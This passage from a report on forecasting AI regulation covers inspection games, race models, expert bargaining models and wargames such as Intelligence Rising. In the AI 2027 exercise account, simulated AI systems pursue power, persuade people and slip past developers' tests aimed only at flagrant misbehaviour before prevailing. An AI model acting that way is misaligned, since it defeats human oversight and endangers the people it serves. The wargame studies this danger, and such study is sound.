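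The score then depends on the question's wording. If an announcement is enough for a yes and the government makes one, a 90% forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the question requires enforcement and there is none, the same forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81. The claim of 9 October shows how easily this can happen, since the question "Will the United States make AI incident reporting mandatory in 2026?" might resolve as yes if judged by headlines but no if judged by the law.

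Forecasters can be wrong to assume that a binding law will take effect on schedule, even when it sets a fixed start date. In 2024 the EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both most of the high-risk duties and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The enforcement powers took effect on time, but the Omnibus, which entered into force six days before the deadline, postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months.

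Enforcement is also difficult to measure. An authority that has fined nobody may be weak, or its rules may have led every company to comply. Fines alone can't distinguish these cases, so forecasters also need evidence of inspections, document requests and changes in companies' behaviour. For the FTC's investigation, that evidence would include whether OpenAI and Anthropic hand over the documents and whether the agency then sues or reaches a settlement it can enforce in court.

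## Game-theoretic models of developers and regulators

How often the FTC inspects a developer depends partly on how many violations it expects to find, and whether the developer obeys the rules depends partly on how likely it thinks an inspection is. A forecaster therefore can't predict one side first and then the other. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other in this way.

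A game model specifies the actors, the options open to each, the payoff each receives for every combination of choices, and what each knows when it chooses. The modeller uses these to derive a reaction function for each actor, which gives its best response to each choice the others could make. The output is usually an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. This comes close to Lucas's remedy because the responses follow from the actors' aims instead of from past statistics, but the forecaster has to know those aims well enough to put numbers on them.

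### An inspection game

Suppose a developer gains 4 by evading a rule. If the regulator audits, a penalty of 10 reduces the developer's payoff to −6. An audit lowers the regulator's payoff by 1, and a missed evasion lowers it by 5. Each cell of the table gives the developer's payoff first.

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer evades | −6, −1 | 4, −5 |
| Developer complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

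No cell is an equilibrium. If the developer evades, the regulator wants to audit. If the regulator audits, the developer prefers to comply, and then the audit wastes money. Once audits stop, evasion pays again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which means that each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The regulator audits with the probability q that makes evasion and compliance equally attractive to the developer:

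4 − 10q = 0, so q = 0.4

The developer evades with the probability p at which an audit saves the regulator exactly what it costs:

5p = 1, so p = 0.2

If the legislature doubles the penalty to 20, the first equation becomes 4 − 20q = 0, so the regulator audits with a probability of only 0.2. The penalty does not appear in the second equation, so the developer still evades with a probability of 0.2. A forecaster who assumed that the audit rate would stay at 0.4 would have expected evasion to stop, because evading would then lose the developer 4 on average. In equilibrium, the higher penalty increases undetected evasion from 12% of cases (0.2 × 0.6) to 16% (0.2 × 0.8).

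To reduce evasion, the legislature has to change the regulator's payoffs. The developer's probability of evading falls to 0.1 if better testing tools halve the cost of an audit, or if a missed violation hurts the regulator twice as much, for instance because voters blame it.

### Opponents are not like the weather

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, analysed a general version of this game with drivers and police. He argued that political scientists often assign fixed probabilities to a thinking opponent's actions. He called this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because Crusoe had only nature to deal with until he found a footprint. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can rely on the probability of rain, since their decision doesn't affect the weather. A driver deciding whether to speed can't rely on a fixed probability of meeting the police, who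 patrol more when people speed and less when they don't.

Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and the supervision of employees. In each case, he wrote, heavier penalties leave the rate of violations unchanged in equilibrium and reduce the amount of monitoring. Rewards for good behaviour have the same effect. He listed several sets of assumptions that lead to the same equilibrium, including one that requires little strategic skill, in which people switch to whichever option is better for them at the time.

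He accepted that a higher fine would reduce violations in the short run, until the police noticed and relaxed enforcement. The short run lasts as long as the regulator takes to respond, so if an agency sets its inspection budget once a year, the static forecast may be roughly right for months.

For evidence, Tsebelis relied on a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, in which Daniel Nagin found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. Tsebelis called this indirect support, but one would expect the same finding if penalties deter crime a little and the data are poor.

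Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis debated in *Crime and Punishment* (1990) whether one-shot, two-player games are enough to analyse crime. Regulators and developers deal with each other for years, and a regulator that can commit to an audit rate does better than in the equilibrium above. Suppose a law requires it to audit with 41% probability, whatever it has found so far. Evasion then loses money on average, so the developer complies, and the regulator's average cost falls from 1 to 0.41. Doubling the penalty helps under such a law, because an audit rate of 21% would then be enough.

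Tsebelis considered police who choose their patrol rate first, and argued that they would want to cut back as soon as people obeyed. He was right, but a fixed inspection schedule is meant to stop the regulator from doing so. Whether a higher fine reduces evasion therefore depends on whether the regulator is free to audit less. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his main criticism of policy analysis had "weathered the storm of commentaries". That criticism also survives the point about fixed schedules, since a forecaster still has to work out what the regulator will do after the fine goes up.

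### What people do in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested the theory on 196 people. Some could steal money from each other, and others could spend money to catch them. When the punishment was higher, the inspectors inspected less, as Tsebelis had argued. But theft also fell, which should not happen in equilibrium. Participants were also slow to learn how their opponents behaved.

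The outcome lies between the forecast that holds inspections constant, which misses the inspectors' response, and the equilibrium forecast, which misses the deterrence. A company's lawyers may learn faster than participants in a laboratory experiment, but they get fewer rounds to practise.

A second experiment tested a model of why companies obey rules even though inspections are rare. In the model, which the economist Winston Harrington proposed in 1988, a regulator sorts companies into two groups by their record, and inspects one group more often and fines it more heavily. A company caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, so it stands to lose more than the fine. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people play this game for money. Compliance changed less sharply than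 the model predicted, and a simple model of limited rationality accounted for the difference.

In the inspection game, a perfectly calculating developer always evades at an audit rate of 39% and always complies at 41%. Cason and Gangadharan's result suggests that real developers' compliance would rise gradually over a wider range of audit rates.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

An inspection game has one developer, but AI products often pass through several companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in medicine. The game has four steps:

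1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and makes it safe to some degree.
4. The specialist adapts it and may add more safety.

Customers pay more for a safer product, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the two companies share revenue equally, each receives 2 for every unit of safety in the final product, and each pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue it would receive. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

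Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8, slightly less than the market already provides. The developer can stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to reach 1.8 alone. The specialist still earns a little (2 × 1.8 − 1.8² = 0.36), so it accepts, and the developer's profit rises to 3.6. Without the rule, the developer would have earned only 2 by doing this, because the specialist would have added only 1 unit.

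| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum of 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Minimum of 1.2 for the developer and 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. By contrast, the last row illustrates how suitable rules for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can count on the other to invest more than it would have chosen alone.

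Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule can backfire in a wide range of settings if the developer would invest something in safety without a rule and the specialist would make a profit. In their illustration, with one developer and three specialists, a rule for specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, while a rule for the developer alone raised it slightly in all three. The European Union is closer to regulating developers alone for now, since it has postponed its duties for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models.

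The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company would invest without a rule, and even a weak minimum could only help. The companies in the model also fully obey the minimum, whereas evasion is the main problem in the inspection game. A forecaster who combined the two models would have to ask whether the developer could leave safety to a specialist that might evade the rule.

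### Regulators that copy one another

Laufer and colleagues treat the regulator's choice as given. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, belongs to a group that builds models in which regulators can also change their behaviour. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) starts with three populations. Users choose whether to adopt AI, developers whether to pay for safety, and regulators whether to pay for enforcing the rules.

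In each encounter, one user meets one developer and one regulator, and each receives a payoff. Individuals then tend to copy members of their own population who earn more. If a randomly chosen peer earns d more, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how strongly payoffs affect imitation. In the group's main simulations β is 0.1, so even a peer who earns 4 more gets copied only 60% of the time. Nobody in this model works out an equilibrium. Successful behaviour just spreads.

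In the basic version, a regulator receives funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcement costs money, so regulators that skip it do better and the others copy them. Enforcement dies out, and developers then stop paying for safety. Users keep using AI if unsafe products still benefit them somewhat, and stop if the products harm them. A heavier penalty for developers changes nothing, because no regulator imposes it.

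Alalawi and colleagues then add a reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers. In one set of their simulations, all users come to trust AI, while developers and regulators keep cycling between strategies. With the payoffs they chose, safe development spreads when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules, and enforcement spreads when more than a third of developers are unsafe. As developers become safer, regulators earn fewer rewards for catching violations, so they stop enforcing. Unsafe development then spreads again until regulators return to enforcement.

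This is the inspection game again, except that behaviour cycles, whereas Tsebelis expected gradual learning to lead to the equilibrium. The equilibrium is the average of this kind of cycle over time, so a forecaster who used it could be right about the average but badly wrong about any particular year.

In a third version, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding. When enforcement costs 0.5 and funding is worth 4, this produces safe development and widespread adoption even if unsafe AI would harm users. When enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding is worth, careful users are not enough to produce safe development.

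The imitation rule fits some regulators better than others. Private audit firms may well compete for business and copy successful rivals, and Alalawi and colleagues mention them as an example of self-interested regulators. The FTC has few peers to copy, and its budget comes from Congress regardless of how widely AI is adopted. Users also need to know which regulators enforce the rules, and this is hard to tell from outside.

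Related models change other parts of the game. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) replaces the regulator with journalists who expose unsafe products. Safe development spreads only if their reports are accurate enough and neither good reporting nor safety costs too much. *Trust or Check?* (2026) lets users deal with the same developer repeatedly and adjust how often they check its system, but does not let regulators evolve. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the users, developers and regulators.

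### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, models competition between governments. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of a hastily built AGI.

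Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating against a cautious rival adds 16 to a country's payoff, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) in general, and subtracts c. If c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival is cautious (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both were cautious, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

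If c is 25, a country with a cautious rival prefers to be cautious too (60 against 51), but one with an accelerating rival still accelerates (35 against 19). The game now has two equilibria, mutual caution and a race, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. The race remains an equilibrium however large c is, because a country whose rival is accelerating loses c whether or not it accelerates too.

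That conclusion depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. If the second country to accelerate added another c, both would receive 60 − 2c in a race, and a country that stayed cautious against an accelerating rival would still receive 44 − c. Mutual caution would then be the only equilibrium for any c above 16.

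They also consider a version in which AGI may arrive in any of many rounds. Suppose c is again 10, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and profits made in the meantime are ignored. If each country must choose one pace permanently, both accelerate as before. But suppose each can see the other's pace and would respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. A country that accelerates first has a 10% chance of gaining 6, if AGI arrives in that round, and a 90% chance of losing 10, because the race continues. It loses 8.4 on average, so both can remain cautious.

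The expected response thus makes restraint possible even with payoffs that would rule it out in a single-round game. Abraham and colleagues stress that this works only if each country can verify what the other is doing. The US–China channel for AI incidents would not by itself show how fast either side was moving.

The model assumes that governments steer their companies. In the summer and autumn of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic paused while the American president opposed a slowdown. Abraham and colleagues also mention that small accidents during a fast race could cause a public backlash and slow the country that accelerated. The model's payoffs leave out this effect, although OpenAI's pauses suggest that accidents can slow a leading developer.

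### Comparisons with real behaviour

The three models use assumed payoffs, and their creators present theorems and simulations but do not test the models against what developers or governments did. Alalawi and colleagues leave such tests to future research. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, still describes linking theoretical models to real-world data as a challenge for research on societies of people and AI systems.

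*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) claims to match reality. In its game, a developer decides how openly to release a model, from no access to full publication, and the regulator exempts sufficiently open models from certain duties. A more open model is cheaper for specialists to improve and saves the developer the cost of running it for customers, but the developer gives up sales revenue and gains mainly in reputation.

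In the equilibrium without regulation, developers tend to keep their strongest models closed and make weaker ones partly or fully open. Qiu and colleagues find the same pattern in practice. Models that perform better have a larger share of closed components, and the best closed models are several months ahead of those with public weights. Google releases less capable open models alongside its stronger closed ones.

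The model matches the observed pattern, but the match is only weak evidence for the model. The pattern was familiar before anyone built the model, and a simpler explanation also fits it: the companies with the most computing power sell access to their models. DeepSeek fits less well, since it published the weights of its strongest model. Most importantly for forecasting, a match for the unregulated case does not test how developers respond to a rule. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models are lighter for open ones, so a much stronger test would have been to predict, before those duties began, which developers were likely to open their models in response.

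### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has tested game models this way more often than anyone else. Since the early 1980s he has forecast political decisions for the CIA and companies. In 1984, five years before Ayatollah Khomeini died, he published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would become Iran's leaders, which they did.

His classic model uses three numbers for each actor, which experts on the subject usually estimate. Position is the outcome the actor wants, on a scale from 0 to 100. Influence is how much it could affect the decision if it tried, and salience is how much it cares about this issue compared with others. Here is an invented example for a law on reporting AI incidents, where 0 means a voluntary scheme and 100 means strict duties with heavy fines.

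| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 20 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Legislators | 60 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Safety groups | 90 | 30 | 100% | 30 |

The model starts from the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side. In this example that is 20, because developers have 72 of the 142 points. In each round of bargaining, every actor estimates whether it would gain by challenging each of the others, given who would support whom. An actor that expects to lose a confrontation offers to move towards its challenger. Each actor accepts the best offer it receives, and all of them take up their new positions before the next round. The model stops when the actors expect to gain too little from continuing, and the forecast is the outcome at that point.

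The best-known figure for the model's accuracy comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, who reported that forecasts made with it were right about 90% of the time. He also reported that the agency's conventional analyses did well. The model's advantage was more in the precision and detail of its forecasts than in how often they were right. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. If informed people would have been right on 85% of the same issues, the model added little accuracy. The figure also depends on what counts as a correct forecast. If the forecast is 46 and the outcome is 55, one judge may count a success because both imply a moderate law, while another may count a failure because the final text includes fines.

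Outsiders have also had trouble checking the model. Bueno de Mesquita published much of the theory but kept the commercial software private. In 2011, Scholz, Calbert and Smith published an attempt to reconstruct an earlier version from his writings.

European Union decisions provided a more open test, because researchers interviewed experts and recorded the participants' positions, their influence and the salience of each issue to them. Robert Thomson and colleagues' *The European Union Decides* (2006) covers 66 legislative proposals and 162 disputed issues. Christopher Achen compared the competing models in that book and found that an average of the positions, weighted by influence and salience, performed about as well as the elaborate bargaining models or better. In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita tested a new model on the same data and reported that it beat its competitors in most tests. This is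 some evidence for the new model, but he was evaluating his own work on decisions whose outcomes were already known.

The weighted average is a useful benchmark because it uses the same expert estimates without the bargaining. If it predicts as well as the bargaining model, the accuracy comes from what the experts know about the actors. In the invented example, the average is 46 and the median is 20. If the experts put the developers' salience at 85% instead of 90%, the average rises by less than one point, while the median rises from 20 to 60.

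### Why equilibrium predictions miss

That jump is an example of a general criticism of game theory, that small changes in a game's assumptions produce big changes in its conclusions. Rasmusen (1992) discusses this criticism and replies that the building blocks of game theory apply to a wide variety of situations and suit actors who differ from one another. Both points can be true, because a flexible theory helps an analyst build a plausible model of almost any dispute, and so the analyst may have several plausible models to choose from before the outcome is known.

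Payoffs are the hardest input to estimate. In the inspection game, the developer's rate of evasion equals the cost of an audit divided by the regulator's loss from a missed violation. If an audit costs 1, the developer evades a fifth of the time when that loss is 5 and half of the time when it is 2. An agency's budget may show what an audit costs, but there is no published measure of how much the head of the agency fears a scandal. Inferring the payoffs from past behaviour gives better numbers, but it brings back some of the reliance on past statistical relationships that Lucas criticised.

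A game may have several equilibria even when its payoffs are right. In the RAND model with a cost of 25, caution and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other. A forecaster then needs evidence from outside the model, such as speeches, treaties and earlier crises. Giving each equilibrium a probability may be more honest than choosing the one that looks more reasonable.

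Actors may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Rauhut's participants learned slowly, and people facing a new situation often reason only a step or two ahead. Rosemarie Nagel demonstrated this in 1995 by offering a prize to whoever picked the number from 0 to 100 closest to two thirds of the average choice. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, and someone who expects everyone else to reason that way should pick 22. Continuing this reasoning leads to 0, the only equilibrium, but the average choice in the first round was about 37.

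When the penalty doubles in the inspection game, evasion may fall to zero, rise to 100%, or stay at the equilibrium rate of 20%, depending on how many steps ahead the two sides think. A developer that thinks one step ahead assumes that the regulator will go on auditing 40% of the time, and stops evading. A regulator that foresees this stops auditing, and a developer that foresees the regulator's decision evades every time. This dependence on how far each side thinks ahead may be one reason why, in Kesten Green's experiments, game theorists predicted the outcomes of real conflicts less accurately than people who acted out the roles.

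## Role-play, wargames and simulated actors

A forecaster who can't tell how many steps ahead each side will think could have people play both sides and see what they decide. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared this method with game theory and expert judgement, using conflicts that had already ended. Exercises about AI use a similar technique, but they depict events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can score them the same way.

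### Green's experiments

Green chose real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, and disguised them where necessary. In one, nurses went on strike over pay. In another, the owners and players of American football teams disagreed about how to divide revenue. Each forecast was a choice from a list of decisions the parties might have reached. He compared four methods:

- Unaided judgement. People read a description of the conflict and pick the decision they think most likely.
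- Game theory. Game theorists read the same description and apply their expertise however they like. Green defined the method as whatever game theorists do with a practical forecasting problem, so they did not have to build a formal model.
- Structured analogies. Experts list earlier conflicts that resemble this one, rate how similar each is, and note which of the listed decisions it ended in. The researcher then takes the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast.
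- Simulated interaction. Each participant takes the role of someone in the conflict. The players meet and negotiate until they reach a decision or run out of time, and their decision is the forecast.

| Method | Forecasters | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | Students | 357 | 32% |
| Unaided judgement | Experts on conflicts | 96 | About 33% |
| Game theory | 23 game theorists | 102 | 31% |
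| Structured analogies | Experts on conflicts | 60 | 45% |
| Simulated interaction | Students | 105 | 62% |

Students who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome correctly about twice as often as game theorists and unaided experts, who did little better than chance. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports the results for students and game theorists on eight conflicts, and Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports those for experts. Picking from the lists of possible outcomes at random would have been right about 28% of the time on five of the eight conflicts, according to *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002). Experts whom Green asked had expected experts to beat students whatever the method.

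Simulated interaction needs many people. The 105 forecasts required 492 participants, nearly five for each, whereas one game theorist could make several forecasts alone.

An earlier paper, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), covered six conflicts. Armstrong's breakdown of its results by conflict suggests that running the same simulation several times would help. In five of the six, more than half of the simulations reached the real decision, so a forecaster who took the most common outcome would have been right. The exception was a protest by artists over government support, where only 29% of the simulations reached the real decision. Among students using unaided judgement, a majority chose the real decision only in the nurses' dispute.

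Green suggested that acting out a conflict might work because role-players keep much of its complexity and emotion, whereas a game theorist has to simplify it radically. One conflict in the earlier paper, over a drug company's policy, gives this explanation some support. It did not involve negotiation between opposing groups, and game theorists did better on it than role-players. Judging by the published averages, they were right about 80% of the time, against 76% for role-players. Armstrong left this case out when he recalculated the results, and it is not among the later eight conflicts. He had already argued that role-playing suits conflicts in which parties interact, but he excluded the case after seeing the results.

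### How far the results can be trusted

Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many people forecast each one. A hundred forecasts of the nurses' dispute reveal much more about that dispute than about strikes in general. The evidence for structured analogies is weaker still. About 27 of the 60 forecasts (45%) were right, compared with about 20 at the unaided experts' rate, and a gap of that size could be due to luck.

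Advocates of the method were also heavily involved in the research. Four of the first six conflicts came from earlier work by Armstrong, who favoured role-playing. Armstrong was also an editor at the journal that published the 2002 paper, and he told Green beforehand that it would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. He said he had feared that reviewers would reject the paper because its findings were surprising. He thought the design's biases favoured game theory, since the game theorists had volunteered and would want their method to look good, while many of the students were simply attending a class. He asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study. Green's 2004 paper added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, and the ranking held, but the paper reused five earlier conflicts and Green was again the researcher.

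The lists of possible decisions made the task easier than real forecasting, where the outcome may be one nobody thought of. Green also wrote some of the descriptions knowing how the conflicts had ended. All the methods used the same descriptions, which limits how much this biases the comparison, but a hint in the text might help people who spend an hour in a role more than people who read it once.

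The main difficulty in applying this result to AI is that it may not transfer. Students have some idea of how an angry nurse or a stubborn manager behaves, but they know less about what a security team tells the head of a frontier developer, and even less about China's leaders. Green's conflicts also ended in a decision by a few parties, whereas the response to an AI incident may involve dozens of organisations over several years. The method looks most promising for narrow questions, such as whether a developer and a regulator will settle a particular case.

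Even a good forecast of this kind may be hard to believe. Before a new market opened, Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of competing generators. The executives acted so differently from how they expected the real companies to behave that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". That is one manager's recollection, but a forecast that only confirmed the executives' beliefs would have been of little use to them.

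### Intelligence Rising

The longest published record of role-play about AI comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked on AI or were training to.

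Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows how advances depend on one another. Teams choose without knowing what the others will do that turn, and may keep their choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and soft power. The tree ends in "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to see whether it is safe.

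Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified twelve recurring patterns, several of which concern responses to pressure:

- Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority themselves.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems from the last generation of AI while companies moved on to the next. In some games they acted firmly on safety early and then turned to other goals.
- States and companies stole one another's research, often in secret and sometimes decisively.
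- In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually broke it.
- A government about to lose the race often attacked to stop the winner.

No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some players paused development earlier, and those games often ended without catastrophe.

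The structure of the game may explain why teams refused to delay at the end, so their refusal may not predict how frontier developers would behave. Radically transformative AI often arrived on the last turn, when a team that waited gave up its chance of winning and had no later turn in which to benefit from its caution. A real company expects to be in business the following year. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it could still hope to sell a later model.

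The rules shape other patterns too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate or prepare in advance. They also made technology advance faster than they expected, to show players how quickly things might change, though they later found this pace surprisingly accurate. After an agreement, the facilitator might ask each team in private whether it would comply or defect, which reminds every team that cheating is possible. So when governments fall behind in the game, the result reflects the designers' view of technology policy and is little evidence for it.

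The evidence comes mostly from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also exchanged lessons as they went, so their memories are not independent. A colleague who had not run any games led a structured session in which each facilitator listed observations separately before they grouped the answers together. This may have reduced the influence of whoever spoke first, but it could not make up for the missing written records.

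Players' ideas about other countries also matter. The facilitators observed that players representing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. But most games took place in Britain and other Western countries, and the facilitators doubted whether confident portrayals were accurate, so this observation is about how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government. Even American players found it hard to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president.

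### How the roles decide the ending

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which people play governments, frontier developers, safety researchers and the AI systems themselves. A participant in two sessions described how differently the two ended.

In the first session, the American government was much more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than the participants expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the alarmed and competent government, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as they expected the real actors to, and the AIs won easily.

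The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more allies, so when it proposed a pause, China was glad to accept a share of the benefits rather than lose the race. China had little to offer an American government that did not fear losing control of AI, and even Brazil would not support China's proposal. The session also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly.

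If this explanation is right, a forecaster should pay more attention to whether Washington becomes alarmed than to whether Beijing does. But one session of each kind can't establish that. The player in charge of the AIs draws their goals from a range of harmful and harmless ones, so luck can affect the ending. In the second session, the AIs sought power within some ethical limits, and the developers missed this because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The AIs were also very persuasive, and the participant was unsure whether real ones would be. To isolate the effect of the roles, the organisers would have to repeat both versions with the same AI goals and different players.

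RAND's Day After AGI exercises study one government's choices more closely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. A facilitator acting as the national security adviser leads a meeting to advise the American president. The participants first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support after passing a threshold that it says represents AGI.

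The advice depended largely on what participants believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety would accept a smaller lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself, since both turns relied on claims they could not verify.

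Predd and colleagues refer to "participants", so their findings should not be read as the choices of serving officials. China's moves were scripted rather than chosen by an opposing team, so the exercise lacked the interaction that seems to have made Green's method work. The exercise is more useful for identifying what a response depends on. A forecaster could track what senior officials say about first-mover advantage and give separate forecasts for an administration that believes in it and one that doesn't.

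### Exploring options and estimating probabilities

A game can reveal a response that nobody had considered, and why someone might choose it, but not how often it would happen in reality. In about a third of the more recent games of Intelligence Rising, competition for chips was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the seizure of chip factories. That share could serve as a forecast only if the players chose as China's leaders would, the facilitators judged the results correctly, and chips mattered as much as the rules imply.

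Repeating a game gives a more complete list of the responses players might choose. If players would choose a particular unexpected response in one game out of ten, the chance of never seeing it is 53% in six games (0.9⁶) but 1% in 43. Repetition does not correct errors in the rules, however. If the rules make defection twice as likely as it is in reality, the estimate from a thousand games will still be about twice the real rate.

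To justify a probability, researchers need to compare a method's earlier forecasts with what happened. Armstrong gives an example from a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-playing gave 42%. The contract was cancelled. The Brier scores are 0.88² = 0.77 and 0.58² = 0.34, so role-playing gave the better forecast, although it also made an agreement more likely than a cancellation. Counting only the most likely outcome, as Green's percentages do, would have marked both methods wrong. This is a single case that Armstrong helped to study, but the same scoring would work for any set of repeated simulations with known outcomes. The published accounts of the AI exercises contain nothing comparable to score.

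### Language models in place of players

With language models, a researcher can run a role-play exercise hundreds of times without recruiting anyone. A program gives a model a description of an actor, such as a chipmaker or a regulator, and of the situation, and asks what the actor does. Other copies of the model play the other parties, and they can all exchange messages and revise their answers.

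Fluent answers from simulated actors are easy to mistake for accurate ones. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models playing people agree with one another too readily, misrepresent the groups they stand for and have political biases. It also cites a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg of 35 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. In 15 of them, the only check was whether the simulated behaviour seemed plausible, and nobody had compared it with anything people had done.

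The choice of language model can matter as much as the policy under study. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, to play a game between users, developers and regulators that Alalawi and colleagues had analysed mathematically. In each run, copies of one model played all three roles. They saw the payoffs but could not talk to each other.

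The researchers then let users base their trust on the regulator's reputation. The mathematical model predicts that this leads to safe development and widespread trust when enforcement is cheap. In single-round games, the GPT-4o agents behaved much as predicted. With the Mistral agents, users stopped trusting AI, developers stopped complying and regulators stopped enforcing. A government that used these simulations to decide whether to publish regulators' records would reach opposite conclusions depending on which language model it used.

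Repeating the game for ten rounds changed the results again. Developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first and then gradually less, while cooperation among the Mistral agents fell and then recovered. The researchers suggest that both the payoffs and attitudes absorbed from training data influence the agents' choices, but they did not test this explanation. They compared the agents with game theory, not with real regulators, so the experiment can't show which model was more accurate.

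### GPS-Bench

Le and colleagues built GPS-Bench, published in September 2026, to make that comparison with reality. It links 1,233 AI laws, regulations and other policy measures to records of whom they affected and how. The researchers reconstruct each actor from public documents dated before the decision, such as votes, company filings and lobbying disclosures, rather than telling a model to act like a typical chipmaker. Measures from before 2024 serve as training cases and later ones as test cases. People annotated 679 cases for the main evaluation.

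The central test is to judge whether a measure helped or harmed each affected actor. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights benefits and harms equally. Always choosing the more common answer would score 0.39.

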